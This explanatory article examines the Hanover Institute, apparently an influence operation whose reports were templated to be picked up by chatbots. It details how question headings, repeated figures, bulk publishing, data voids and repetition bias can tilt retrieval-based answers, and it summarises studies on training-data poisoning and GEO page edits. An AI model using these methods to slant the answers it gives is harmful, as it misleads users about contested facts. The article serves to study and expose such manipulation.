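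In its own account, the institute refers to unnamed "researchers", and people may well have reviewed the drafts. At 250 words a minute, one person would need almost 24 hours to read everything that Hanover published on 12 and 13 August. A small team could have read it all in two days, but checking the sources would have taken much longer. 404 Media found passages that it compared to "word salad", including the sentence "The reframe is the denominator." An attentive editor would probably have rewritten that sentence, so any human review was likely light for at least some reports.

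## How the pages and the site were shaped for chatbots

The template that helped Piro publish so quickly also gives Hanover's reports a form that suits chatbots. A retrieval-based chatbot needs a page that matches one of its search queries and a self-contained passage on that page, but seldom all 4,500 words of a report. "Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?", dated 10 August 2026, has more than 20 self-contained passages.

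### One report from top to bottom

The headline begins with a question that a user could type word for word, which could help at the search step, when the engine compares a query with the pages in its index. Query rewriting may change the user's wording, but the query would probably still contain "Israel", "war crimes" and "Gaza", which are all in the headline. Topic tags below it add narrower terms, such as "Rome Statute", the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

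The text opens with the answer. In the first sentence, the Hanover Institute writes that no court has entered a verdict, and that the furthest any court has gone is the ICC's November 2024 decision to issue arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The next three sentences cover investigators' findings, Israel's own figures on aid and the dispute over the word "genocide". A system that reads only the top of the page therefore gets a complete short answer, which could help the page at the selection step. When the chatbot writes its reply, it can paraphrase the paragraph almost in order.

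Five "key findings" follow. One explains the standards of proof in the Rome Statute, two give Israeli figures for aid, one gives a Palestinian estimate of Gaza's population, and one reports a study of antisemitic comments on Facebook. Each is short and names its source, so a chatbot could use any of them separately.

None of the five mentions that a UN commission of inquiry, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International have published findings of war crimes by Israel. Those findings bear more directly on the headline than a population estimate does. Hanover reports them, but the opening refers only to "three named investigative bodies", and the names first appear in the second section of the main text.

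That main text has eight subheadings, all of them questions. The first sentence under "Which bodies have formally found war crimes in Gaza?" lists the bodies and the dates. Most of the other sections also begin by answering their question, so each works as a small question-and-answer page. If a chatbot splits the user's question into several queries, every subheading gives the report another chance to match one. When the chatbot then looks for a passage, the answer is directly below words that resemble its query.

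Hanover repeats some figures throughout, such as Israel's count of food entering Gaza, 1,778,363 metric tons, which appears at least six times, in the opening, the key findings, the main text, a table, the conclusion and the FAQ. The figure comes from COGAT, the Israeli defence ministry unit that coordinates aid. Hanover discloses that COGAT is a party to the conflict and that the weights come from suppliers' declarations, because COGAT did not weigh the goods at the crossings.

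The dates are a bigger problem than the source. The count runs from 10 October 2025 to 7 June 2026, and the title of COGAT's document shows that it covers the ceasefire. The ICC issued its warrants, which include a charge of starvation as a method of warfare, almost 11 months before that period began. The figure can't show how much food reached Gaza in the months that the charge concerns, but Hanover presents it in the conclusion as a count "against the starvation allegation". Other Israeli totals in the report do include earlier months, but the opening paragraph gives only the ceasefire figure. Hanover prints the dates beside the number, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch, but a chatbot's one-sentence summary might leave the dates out.

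The page ends with an FAQ and a list of 13 sources:

| Type of source | Number |
|---|---|
| Israeli government bodies | 5 |
| The American Jewish Committee, NGO Monitor and the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs | 3 |
| Peer-reviewed studies of antisemitism or attitudes towards Jews | 3 |
| The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics | 1 |
| The Rome Statute | 1 |

The list does not include the UN commission, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty or the ICC's decision, although the main text describes what all four concluded. Readers who want to check those conclusions have to find the documents themselves.

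Hanover labels its sources with terms such as "Peer-reviewed" and "self-reported by a party to the conflict". These labels could make the page seem reliable when a chatbot selects sources, and they give the chatbot wording it can use in its answer. Accurate labels also help human readers. Two of the three peer-reviewed studies are labelled "abstract-sourced", meaning Hanover relied on the abstract instead of the full paper. In one of those two studies, researchers ran experiments in which they showed British participants material about the war, but Hanover twice calls the study correlational.

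Piro distributes Hanover's report for an Israeli government agency, so by the rule Hanover applies to COGAT, the report is also the work of a party to the conflict. A chatbot that takes one passage from the middle of the page will probably leave out the notice at the bottom.

### One finding in several lengths

Hanover's study of 1,976 Gaza-war headlines has the same structure and uses the institute's own data. Its central result is that, among headlines about a violent act that name an actor, 79.8% name Israel. This result appears in the line under the title, the opening paragraph, the key findings, the main text and the conclusion, so a chatbot can find a suitable version whether it needs a sentence or a paragraph. One key finding also ends with a credit to the "Hanover Institute headline corpus", so a chatbot that quotes the finding may also name the institute.

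The study has seven subheadings phrased as questions and an FAQ of eight questions, which mostly repeats the main text in plainer words. One question is whether naming Israel more often means that coverage is biased, and the answer begins with "No" and then gives the reason. Someone who has just read the study learns little from the FAQ, which is more useful to a search engine or chatbot looking for that exact question, or to a person who skips to the end.

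Short summaries can also mislead. The line under the title gives the named actor as Israel "80% of the time and no one 23%", which adds up to more than 100% because the percentages have different bases. Israel is the actor in 233 of the 292 headlines that name one, while 89 of all 381 headlines about violence name nobody. Israel's share of all 381 is 61%. The main text makes the bases clear, but a chatbot that used only the summary line would repeat the percentages without them.

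### Features that ordinary publishers share

Question headlines, summaries and FAQs are much older than chatbots. The earlier articles on the "most moral army" slogan from the Institute for National Security Studies and Unpacked also begin with the question. Companies now get the same advice for AI. A marketing article by the software firm Salesforce recommends researching the long, natural-language questions people ask, such as which customer-management software is best for a small business. Few people may type any one of these questions, but those who do have a specific need.

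None of these features shows by itself that Piro was writing for chatbots. Their consistency is somewhat better evidence, because Hanover uses nearly the same structure for a legal question, a study of headlines and a comparison of universities, and an editor thinking only of human readers might have structured each differently. But a template also saves work, and this one could have been meant for Google's ordinary search.

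The Hanover Institute clearly thought about people who type questions into machines. Its report on racial bias in language models opens with chatbot users who wonder whether the answer depends on which group they ask about, which is natural for a report about chatbots. But the study of explainer videos also begins with a person searching for "Israel Palestine explained".

The reports cite real sources but don't link to them, which is unusual for web publishing, as 404 Media noticed. The source list for the war-crimes report gives the names of websites and the identification numbers of academic papers, so readers can check the sources, but only slowly. The lack of links fits poorly with the institute's request that readers judge its work by its sources, though it may just be a limit of the template.

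### How a true sentence can tilt an answer

The sentence "No court has entered a verdict" accurately describes the record that Hanover presents, but it is about courts, and the user asked whether Israel is committing war crimes. If a chatbot puts that sentence first and adds little else, the user may conclude that the accusation is weak.

Hanover's own report explains why the lack of a verdict is little reason to doubt that Israel committed war crimes. The ICC cannot try people in their absence, and no country has arrested Netanyahu or Gallant, so there would be no verdict yet whether or not the crimes took place. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of having no verdict by August 2026 was 99% if Israel had committed war crimes and 100% if it hadn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the lack of a verdict would multiply the odds of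 guilt by 0.99. That should change almost nobody's mind, but in a short answer the lack of a verdict reads like a reason for doubt.

A chatbot could also skew its answer the other way by using only the page's statement that three bodies have found war crimes. The accusation would then sound legally settled, and the user would not learn that these investigators apply their own standards of evidence and cannot convict anyone. A fair short answer would mention both the findings and the lack of a verdict, and would add that the same UN commission found war crimes by Hamas. Hanover's opening paragraph comes fairly close, because its second sentence mentions the findings against Israel.

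The slant comes mainly from the order of the material and from what the shorter summaries leave out. For example, the FAQ has a question on whether any body has found that Hamas committed war crimes, and the answer is "Yes". It has no matching question about Israel, although the answer on Hamas mentions the commission's findings on Israel in passing. A chatbot could therefore pick up "no court" for Israel and "yes" for Hamas, even though Hanover writes that no court has convicted anyone of war crimes in Gaza.

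Hanover takes the argument about courts further in its report on starvation. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, it argues that a seventh organisation reaching the same conclusion doesn't make it an "adjudicated finding", because each organisation gathered material, applied its own threshold and published. This is correct as a point of law but poor guidance on what to believe, since agreement between organisations that examined the evidence separately normally makes a conclusion more likely. Hanover's objection would be stronger if they had all relied on the same evidence, but following the same procedure doesn't show that they did.

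### Reports that do not help Israel's case

Wullman, following the Guardian, writes that the reports consistently frame evidence in ways that blunt criticism of Israel, but some of them don't fit that description well. The Hanover Institute's *Have Israeli Heavy Bombs Wiped Out Entire Families and Neighborhoods?* (2026) opens with "Yes" and cites a Reuters report that a single air strike on a family home killed 35 people. The line under the headline is more guarded about neighbourhoods, calling their destruction "described rather than counted". The format makes any first sentence easy for a chatbot to copy, whichever side it favours, and a chatbot that copied this opening would still give an answer damaging to Israel.

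Responsible Statecraft points out that Israeli Prime Minister Netanyahu has blamed European and Qatari money for hostility to Israel and Jews on American campuses. The study of 20 American universities contradicts this, and the Hanover Institute calls the foreign-funding explanation "weak and full of exceptions". Cornell, for example, reports the most foreign money of the 20, $4.2 billion, but has a middling rate of antisemitic incidents.

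The correlation between funding and incidents was 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 20 universities, even a random sample would be consistent with a correlation anywhere from 0 to about 0.7, and Hanover acknowledges that its sample wasn't random. The data therefore don't justify calling the relationship "weak". The number of arrests at protests in spring 2024 correlated much more strongly with incidents, at 0.81. Hanover warns that this does not show that protests cause antisemitism. Still, the result is hardly awkward for Israel, because it draws attention to the campuses where Gaza protests were most heavily policed.

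In several reports, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy also says it is not claiming to have found bias. In its study of 36 explainer videos, it counted 555 sentences about violence, of which 206 named Israel as the actor and 198 named a Palestinian or Hamas actor. It describes these as counts of language, which can't show bias. It also found essentially no antisemitic tropes in the videos.

The headline study has a similar disclaimer, but its conclusion could give a different impression. In it, Hanover imagines someone at a stoplight scrolling past headlines in which Israel "struck" or "killed", and connects the pattern with the image of Jews as people who act upon others. The conclusion also places antisemitism outside the study's scope. A chatbot that used the FAQ would report that the study made no finding of bias, while one that used the conclusion might suggest a link to prejudice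 that Hanover never measured.

Critics sometimes overstate the slant of Hanover's reports. Hanover's summary of its report on anti-Zionism and antisemitism says that research "does not settle" whether the two are the same, but Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* describes the reports as trying to suggest that they are.

Honest researchers might publish reports like these, but so might a publisher that needed chatbots and readers to trust its site, because a source that always favours one side is easier to dismiss. A count of the conclusions in all 124 reports would be better evidence of which explanation is right than cases that either side has picked.

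### The look of a think tank

Alice Lee, the NewsGuard analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the site was "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank", pointing to its generic name, its layout and its red, white and blue colour scheme. The filed pages fit her description. The menu offers "Research", "Methodology" and "About", and the reports come in formats such as "Data Report" and "Trend Analysis" and include a standard statement that they "take no policy positions". AIthropology Lab also points to the charts, technical language and academic references. It argues that propaganda has always had to look like something else and now also has to look like knowledge to a machine.

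The site's colours and layout can influence people but make little difference to a chatbot, which usually receives a web page as text. The name matters more because it can appear in the link under an answer. A user who sees "Hanover Institute for Public Policy" there may trust the answer without visiting the site. The name can also replace the original source's name. If a chatbot takes the food figure from the war-crimes report and cites only Hanover, the user sees a number from Israel's defence ministry attributed to a research institute.

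Lee also said that LLMs favour concrete statistics and strong citations, which all of the articles have. This is an analyst's general judgement, and experiments can test it better than reading the pages can. The citations are weaker than they look, though. Responsible Statecraft notes that Hanover describes its cited research as "peer-reviewed and academic" but often cites the Israeli military and Foreign Ministry. Only three of the 13 sources in the war-crimes report are peer-reviewed. Hanover may use "research" to mean only the academic studies it cites, but a casual reader would probably expect more such studies.

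The think-tank look doesn't prove an intention to deceive, since a real institute might choose the same generic design and Hanover discloses its funding.

### The llms.txt file

The file that 404 Media found is an llms.txt file, which is separate from the reports. The programmer Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024. An llms.txt file has a fixed address on a website and uses Markdown, a simple notation for headings and links. It normally contains the site's name, a short summary and a list of important pages with descriptions. An LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the menus and code in ordinary web pages take up space, so a clean guide could save effort. Unlike robots.txt, an older file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit, an llms.txt file only makes suggestions.

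The llms.txt file probably didn't help Hanover much. It works only if AI companies program their systems to look for it, and nothing obliges them to. Google tells website owners that they don't need a special AI text file to appear in its AI answers. John Mueller, who advises website owners for Google, wrote in April 2025 that no AI service he knew of had said it was using llms.txt, and that server logs showed the services weren't even checking for it. This may have changed since, and Google can't speak for OpenAI or Perplexity.

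The llms.txt file also has no obvious role in how a chatbot usually answers a question. Candidate pages come from a search index, and listing a page in llms.txt does not add it to that index. The file could be more useful to an AI agent that is already on the site and needs to find its way around. Hanover's server logs would show which programs requested the file, but only the people who run the site or its server can see those logs.

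Human visitors have no use for the file, but some website software creates it automatically, so its presence may reflect the choice of software more than a separate decision about chatbots.

### Res and its connection to the site

Hanover's likely supplier, Res, specialises in visibility to AI. Porath describes its product as an online service that analyses how chatbots find sources and present information, then shows companies how to create content that chatbots are likely to treat as credible and cite. This description covers what Res offers customers in general and doesn't establish what it did for Hanover.

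The known evidence comes from Politico's investigation. According to Politis, Politico found a copy of Hanover's homepage on Res's own website, and the copy disappeared after Politico asked the company for comment. Res probably had the copy because it was building or hosting the site, or because Piro was using its software. The copy does not show who chose the topics or wrote the reports.

Calcalist says that Res built and operated the website, which suggests an active contractor. Porath writes that the site was built "using" Res, which could mean that Piro used the software with little help. Porath also attributes this information to documents, apparently Piro's filings, but that is probably a mistake because the June filings do not name Res. The evidence supports little more than the claim that the site used Res's technology.

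### AI Story Optimization

Piro sells a service called AI Story Optimization for influencing chatbot answers. Rosenberg advertised it on LinkedIn in July 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft. He wrote that people get "one confident paragraph" when they ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity about a type of product, and that Piro had spent months "reverse-engineering" how the chatbots produce that paragraph.

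In a passage of the post that 404 Media quotes, Rosenberg says Piro first identifies where a brand's story is "thin, inconsistent, or missing", then strengthens the signals that shape how AI explains it. For Israel, this could mean finding questions on which chatbots have few sources that present its case and publishing pages about those questions. Hanover's choice of questions would fit such a plan, but anyone listing common questions about the war would choose many of the same ones.

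*Does AI tell the right story about your brand?*, Piro's sales page for the service, describes a loop of five activities called Listen, Measure, Create, Defend and Orchestrate. The table compares them with what outsiders have observed at Hanover.

| What Piro advertises | What outsiders have observed at Hanover |
|---|---|
| Listen: map what models read, including Reddit, YouTube and reviews | Published studies of YouTube videos and of Reddit's search, but no such map |
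| Measure: track a client's visibility and citations against competitors | No published tracking results |
| Create: structured content "engineered to be lifted into an answer" | Direct answers under question headings, key findings and FAQs |
| Defend: deal with damaging material that models can read | Reports on accusations such as starvation and war crimes |
| Orchestrate: get a reply "published and cited before the week is out" | More than 100 reports in about a week, and citations by ChatGPT and Perplexity within eight days |

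The match is closest in the form of the content and the speed of publication. This is good circumstantial evidence that Piro used the same method for Israel, especially because the same small company was selling the service and publishing the reports in the same summer. But neither the filings nor Rosenberg's statement to Politico confirms this, and the studies of YouTube and Reddit could instead reflect an interest in where people get their information.

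Piro's claims about its results deserve more caution than its description of the method. On its sales page, Piro claims to have made a little-known brand "the story an AI engine tells" within one week, ahead of a much larger competitor. It offers to repeat the prompt in front of a client, but it does not name the brand or the chatbot, or say how many prompts it tried. Since chatbot answers vary, a company that tries many prompts can expect some successes by chance, and even a prompt that works every time shows little about other prompts.

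Piro also tells customers that most of what shapes an AI recommendation is content they don't own. A website under a separate name fits that view, because it puts figures from Israeli ministries somewhere other than a government page. The number of reports fits less well with the sales page's claim that the brands that appear in AI answers aren't the ones that "built the most pages". Further down the page, though, Piro writes that the engine rewards the story that is clearest, best sourced and "most repeated across the record".

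## Why publishing many pages can change a chatbot's answer

Publishing 124 pages instead of one can help a publisher influence a chatbot's answer in two ways. It can raise the chance that a search returns at least one page from the site. If several pages reach the model together, they can also make a claim look more widely supported than it is. How much the extra pages help depends on how the search engine picks its results.

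### How a search engine scores a page by meaning

Older search methods rank a page highly if it often contains the words in the query, especially the rarer ones. Many newer systems also compare meanings, so a query about "hunger" can find a page about "food shortages". They use a neural network to convert each text into an embedding, a list of usually several hundred numbers. Developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

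The search engine can treat each list as an arrow and measure the angle between two arrows. The usual score is the cosine of that angle, known as cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

q is the embedding of the query and d is the embedding of a page or passage. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

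Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a text is about food and one for how much it is about law. A query on hunger in Gaza might be (4, 1), a page on aid deliveries (3, 1) and a page on arrest warrants (1, 4). The aid page scores 0.997 and the warrants page 0.47, so the aid page ranks first. In real embeddings, individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

A high similarity score shows that a page is on the right subject, but the page may still be wrong. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) searched Google for statements such as "vaccines cause autism" and also got pages that argued the opposite. Commercial search engines combine similarity with other signals, such as a site's reputation, and do not publish the full formula.

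Only the best-scoring pages go to the model, because long inputs cost money and slow down the answer. Naphade's experiment imitated a retrieval-based chatbot by taking the top ten Google results for each search and selecting the paragraph from each page that was closest to the question. The models received about nine paragraphs per question, or roughly 3,500 words, which is less than one average Hanover report. Commercial chatbots may use more or less text, but a page just below the cut-off has no more influence than a page at the bottom of the list. Few pages make the cut-off, so a publisher gains from having more pages that could.

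### Many questions, or many pages on one question

Flooding can be wide or deep. In wide flooding, a publisher writes one page for each of many questions, so that it has a relevant page whichever one a user asks. In deep flooding, it writes several pages on the same question, so that they can take up several places in one set of results and leave fewer for other publishers.

Hanover's titles suggest that it mainly used wide flooding. *How Have the Israeli and Palestinian Populations Grown* (2026) is about demography, while *Does Amnesty International Describe Israel's Actions as Genocide and Apartheid?* (2026) covers Amnesty's publications. Other reports deal with the Rothschilds and the "most moral army" slogan, and Responsible Statecraft lists one on what caused the displacement of Palestinians in 1948. A search on one of these subjects would probably not return the reports on the others.

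The Hanover Institute also published several reports on closely related questions about Gaza. *Why Does US Media Undercount the Gaza Death Toll?* (2026) shares much of its material with the reports on what will happen to Gaza's civilians and on whether the campaign was "unrestrained". A fourth report covers the documentary record of civilian harm, and Novara Media mentions a fifth, on whether Hamas accounts for deaths it caused itself. A question about the death toll could lead a chatbot to any of the five.

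Several Hanover Institute reports also cover Zionism, including *What Is Zionism?* (2026), *Are Zionism and Judaism the Same Thing?* (2026), the "End Game of Zionism" report, and two reports on anti-Zionism. Those last two, "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" and "Is Anti-Zionism a Fig Leaf for Antisemitism?", address nearly the same question. The Jerusalem Post found the second one on the site. A search engine that compares meanings would probably give them similar scores for either question.

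Piro may not have planned these overlaps. People ask the same thing in many ways, so a long list of real questions would contain near-duplicates, and an LLM working through the list would write a report for each.

Piro was at least watching what Americans search for. In June 2026 the Hanover Institute used Google Trends to track 18 search terms that it considers possible inputs to antisemitism, and found that searches for 15 of them had risen over the year. Searches for "anti-Zionism" were up about 209%, "zionism" 60% and "rothschild" 37%, and Hanover has reports on all three. The institute presents the study as research and does not connect it to its choice of headlines. Its anti-Zionism report is dated a day before the study, so the dates don't show that the study led to the report.

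### The chance that at least one page appears

Suppose that page number i has a chance pᵢ of being among the candidate pages for a certain query. Its chance of missing out is then 1 − pᵢ. If the pages' chances are independent, meaning that one page's success has no bearing on another's, the chance that all of them miss out is the product of these numbers. The chance that at least one gets in is therefore

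1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where the symbol ∏ means "multiply together for all the pages".

According to Wullman, the site published 124 reports in the first nine days. If each had an independent 2% chance of appearing in a chatbot's answer, the chance of at least one appearing would be 1 − 0.98¹²⁴, or about 92%.

This case is unrealistic, because most of the reports have no chance for any one query. A search on food deliveries will not return the report on the Rothschilds. More plausibly, two of the reports fit the query and have a 20% chance each, while the other 122 have none. The chance that the search returns at least one report is then 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

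The other 122 reports add nothing to that answer, but they matter when users ask about other subjects. If 124 people each ask about the subject of a different report, and each report has a 20% chance of being among the candidates, Hanover can expect to be among them about 25 times. Publishing on many subjects therefore mainly increases the number of questions on which a site can appear, and does much less for its chance on any particular question.

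The formula also assumes that the reports' chances of appearing are independent, which is almost certainly untrue of Hanover's. The reports share a website and a template, and were launched within a few days of each other. If a search engine ranks the site poorly or hasn't indexed it, every report is affected. Suppose the engine has a 50% chance of ranking the site normally. If it does, each report has a 4% chance of appearing, and if it doesn't, none will appear. The average chance per report is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of the 124 appears drops from 92% to 50%.

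Two similar pages can also affect each other directly. They might always appear together because they match the same queries, or never appear together because the engine shows only one page per site. The table gives the results for all these invented cases.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one page |
|---|---|
| 124 pages at 2% each, independent | 92% |
| 124 pages at 4% each if the engine ranks the site normally (an even chance), otherwise zero | 50% |
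| Two pages at 20% each, never together | 40% |
| Two pages at 20% each, independent | 36% |
| Two pages at 20% each, always together | 20% |

Query rewriting, in which a chatbot turns one question into several searches, raises the chance that at least one report appears in the results. If the chatbot runs three searches, and two reports each have a 20% chance of appearing in each one, that chance is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. This is also an upper estimate, because three searches on the same subject tend to return many of the same pages.

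### Data voids

A page's chance of being found depends heavily on how many others compete with it. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gave the name "data void" to a search term for which relevant material is scarce, missing or "deeply problematic". One example is "underwater basket weaving", which few people search for compared with "basketball". Someone with an agenda can fill such a gap before anyone else has a reason to write about the subject.

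News organisations, UN agencies, governments and human rights groups have written about the war in Gaza in great detail, so the subject is not a data void. But a particular wording may be much rarer. Far fewer pages probably contain the phrase "end game of Zionism" than discuss what Zionists want, so a search that matched exact words could put Hanover's report near the top.

Search by meaning removes much of this advantage, because it can match the unusual phrase to pages that discuss the same idea in ordinary words. Query rewriting may also replace the phrase before the search begins. Answering a question that few pages address is more useful to a publisher than using unusual wording. The question of whether Hamas's figures include deaths that Hamas caused, for example, is narrower than the question of how many people have died, so fewer pages are likely to answer it directly. Chatbots sometimes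 follow a broad search with a very specific one that few people would type, which may create more of these opportunities for publishers.

New pages have much more influence when few existing pages answer the same question. Suppose a chatbot reads ten search results, and a publisher adds three pages on a question that three existing pages already answer. All six fit, so the publisher supplies half of the relevant material. If 200 pages already answered the question and the search engine picked ten of the 203 at random, it would have about a 14% chance of picking at least one of the new pages, and they would fill 1.5% of the places on average. Real search engines rank pages, so a new site competing with 200 established ones would probably do worse.

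Pages published in bulk can also make up a larger share of the search results than of the pages available. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) added AI-written pages, styled for search engine optimization, to a pool of documents. When 67% of the pool was AI-written, more than 80% of the results were. The answers stayed about as accurate, so checking the facts alone would not have revealed the change in sources. Hanover could hardly supply two thirds of all pages on the war, but it might do so for a question that almost nobody else has addressed.

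Golebiewski and boyd described a somewhat different tactic. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls people who wanted to build "an ecology" around new terms rather than lead readers to a single website. Hanover puts everything on one site, which makes its reports easier to trace.

To find out which of Hanover's questions were data voids, a researcher could search the web for each headline, exclude Hanover's site and count the pages that answer it. The result would be approximate, because new pages have appeared since August.

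### When repetition looks like agreement

A reader who finds the same claim in three independent sources has good reason to trust it more. Suppose a claim starts at even odds of being true and each independent source doubles those odds. Three sources bring them to 8 to 1, or 89%. If the second and third sources copied the first, the odds should stay at 2 to 1, or 67%, so a model that treats the copies as independent will be far too confident.

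For example, three of Hanover's reports on deaths in Gaza cite an estimate by the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs that at most 41,000 civilians had died of war-related causes. The center started with the Gaza health ministry's total of about 67,000 deaths and subtracted estimated natural deaths and Israel's estimate of 21,000 Hamas fighters killed. A chatbot that retrieved all three reports would find the same figure three times, even though it comes from a single calculation.

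In all three reports, the Hanover Institute attributes the ceiling to the Jerusalem Center and points out that nobody has independently confirmed either input. A model that takes the attributions into account could therefore identify the shared source. The reports also cite the ministry's count of 67,075 deaths, so repetition can strengthen a Palestinian figure as easily as one that suits Israel. The repetition is harder to notice when the pages are on different websites. If a chatbot linked to both Hanover and the Jerusalem Center for the ceiling, the user would see two organisations cited, though only the Jerusalem Center had produced the figure.

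Experiments suggest that models give too much weight to repetition. Naphade asked four models a yes-or-no question and gave them documents that all opposed the answer they would otherwise have given. The documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

| Model | Changed its answer, distinct documents | Changed its answer, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
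| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With every model, the paraphrases changed more answers than the distinct documents did. However, among the answers that changed, changing them took an average of about two paraphrases but only about one and a half distinct documents, so each paraphrase wasn't necessarily more persuasive. Naphade also left out web addresses and dates, so the models couldn't have detected that documents came from the same site. A chatbot given three pages with the name "Hanover Institute" on them has evidence of a shared source that these models lacked.

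In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting claims about an invented person, building or organisation, each attributed to a different invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

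The agencies and newspapers in Schuster and colleagues' study were all fictional, so the models had no information about them beyond their names, but they still favored the institutional sources. The study did not test think tanks, but a name like "Hanover Institute for Public Policy" might have a similar effect.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of the models. It found signs that most models detect at least some forms of dependence between sources. It also found that models adopt an error more readily when it matches an answer they already treat as plausible. This suggests that publishing many pages should have more effect when the pages support an answer the model was already close to giving.

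Both experiments on repetition used models older than those behind ChatGPT and Perplexity in August 2026, and many were much smaller. Naphade found that larger models generally changed their answers less in response to documents, so the chatbots people use may be harder to sway. Asking a chatbot whether Hanover's reports influenced it would not give a reliable answer. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document had affected its answer most, it picked the right one only 26% of the time.

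### What search engines and chatbots can do about flooding

A search engine can compare the text of its results and drop pages that are nearly identical. This works against simple copying but would miss most of Hanover's reports, which reuse figures and phrases in differently worded articles. Limiting the number of results from each site would work better against many pages from one site, since only one or two of Hanover's reports could then appear. A publisher could get around the limit by spreading its pages over many websites, as the pro-Russian Pravda network does.

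The chatbot can also group the results by source before passing them to the model. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes a system that does this so that extra copies add no weight. The system has to identify the records that belong together. This is easy for pages on one website but difficult for separate websites that all took a number from the same ministry.

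An easier option is to tell the model in its instructions which pages share a source, but this may also make it discount evidence that really is independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the effect of distinct documents shrank by 0.04 to 0.12 log-odds, or only one to three percentage points for a claim at even odds. Schuster and colleagues instead retrained models, which reduced the bias towards repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

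Search engines can favour sites with a long record and links from other sites. A site launched in August 2026 would start with little of either, which may be Hanover's biggest obstacle on well-covered questions. But this obstacle varies between systems. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google's ordinary search with its AI Overviews (the AI answers above the search results) and its Gemini chatbot model. Ordinary search was more likely to return popular sites and those of government or educational institutions. The sources also differed so much that a site's poor rank in one system does little to predict its chances in another.

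Ranking methods can also filter out some bad pages. When Yu and colleagues added deliberately harmful pages to their pool, a standard word-matching method let through about 19% of the harmful content, and rankers that used an LLM let through less. But those rankers might not filter out a Hanover report that has accurate figures and named sources.

*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (Google, 2024) announced a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, with little or no value to users, whether people or AI wrote them. Google now also treats attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine as spam. It uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, and can lower a site's rank or remove it from the results.

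Hanover partly fits this description because it published very quickly, probably with an LLM, and many of its reports combine figures from other publications, often the same ones. But Google's examples concern pages that add no value for users. Hanover's defenders could point to its original data, limitations sections and comparisons of figures otherwise scattered across many documents. Google would have to judge Piro's main purpose and the usefulness of each kind of report, which is harder than spotting copied text.

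Google has a separate rule against "doorway" pages, which target similar search queries and then send users to another page. The twin reports on anti-Zionism target similar queries, but each is meant to be the page people read, so this rule fits them poorly.

A penalty from Google would affect all of Hanover's reports at once, and shared risks like this make 124 pages worth much less than the simple formula suggests. However, the penalty would apply only to Google's own results. ChatGPT can use other search providers, and each would decide separately whether to penalize the reports.

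### The training route

Publishing many pages could also change a chatbot's answers through its training data. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) warn that models may absorb even more mass-produced content than people do. A training program processes whatever the developer has collected, including repetitive text that a human reader would soon give up on.

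This route appears to take little effort. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in an LLM. Hanover published half that number of reports in nine days. The researchers' documents contained a rare phrase followed by gibberish, and the trained models then produced gibberish whenever a prompt included the phrase. About the same number of documents worked for all the model sizes they tested, although the larger models had trained on far more text.

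The researchers' result doesn't show that another 126 reports would change a model's answers about the war. The researchers were in effect filling a data void, because their phrase appeared almost nowhere else in the training data. But a model will have been trained on a huge number of other texts relevant to a question such as "Is Israel committing war crimes in Gaza?" The publisher would also need to change the answer to ordinary questions in many different wordings, which is much harder than linking one fixed phrase to one odd response.

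The reports would first have to get into the training data. Sadeddine and colleagues describe developers' efforts to use reliable sources, filter out problematic content and detect poisoned data. If any of Hanover's material influences a future model through its training data, it will most likely be details that appear nowhere else, such as the results of its headline study.

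## What measurements and experiments show about which pages get cited

Researchers have used other websites' pages to test many of the features found in Hanover's reports, such as question headlines, FAQs, figures and references. The first experiments gave a model a fixed set of pages and recorded how it used them. Later studies also included the earlier step of searching for pages, which affected which pages got cited far more than most page features did.

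### The first experiment on GEO

*GEO* by Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" and tested page edits on 1,000 search queries. For each query, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote an answer with citations, using the text of Google's top five results. An LLM then rewrote one of the five pages, chosen at random, in one of nine ways, and GPT-3.5 generated the answer again.

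A page's visibility was its share of the answer, based on the number of words in the sentences that cited it, with later sentences counting less. Each answer was divided among five pages, so an unedited page's share averaged about a fifth.

| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Added quotations | 27.2% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% |
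| Added references | 24.6% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| More keywords from the query | 17.7% |

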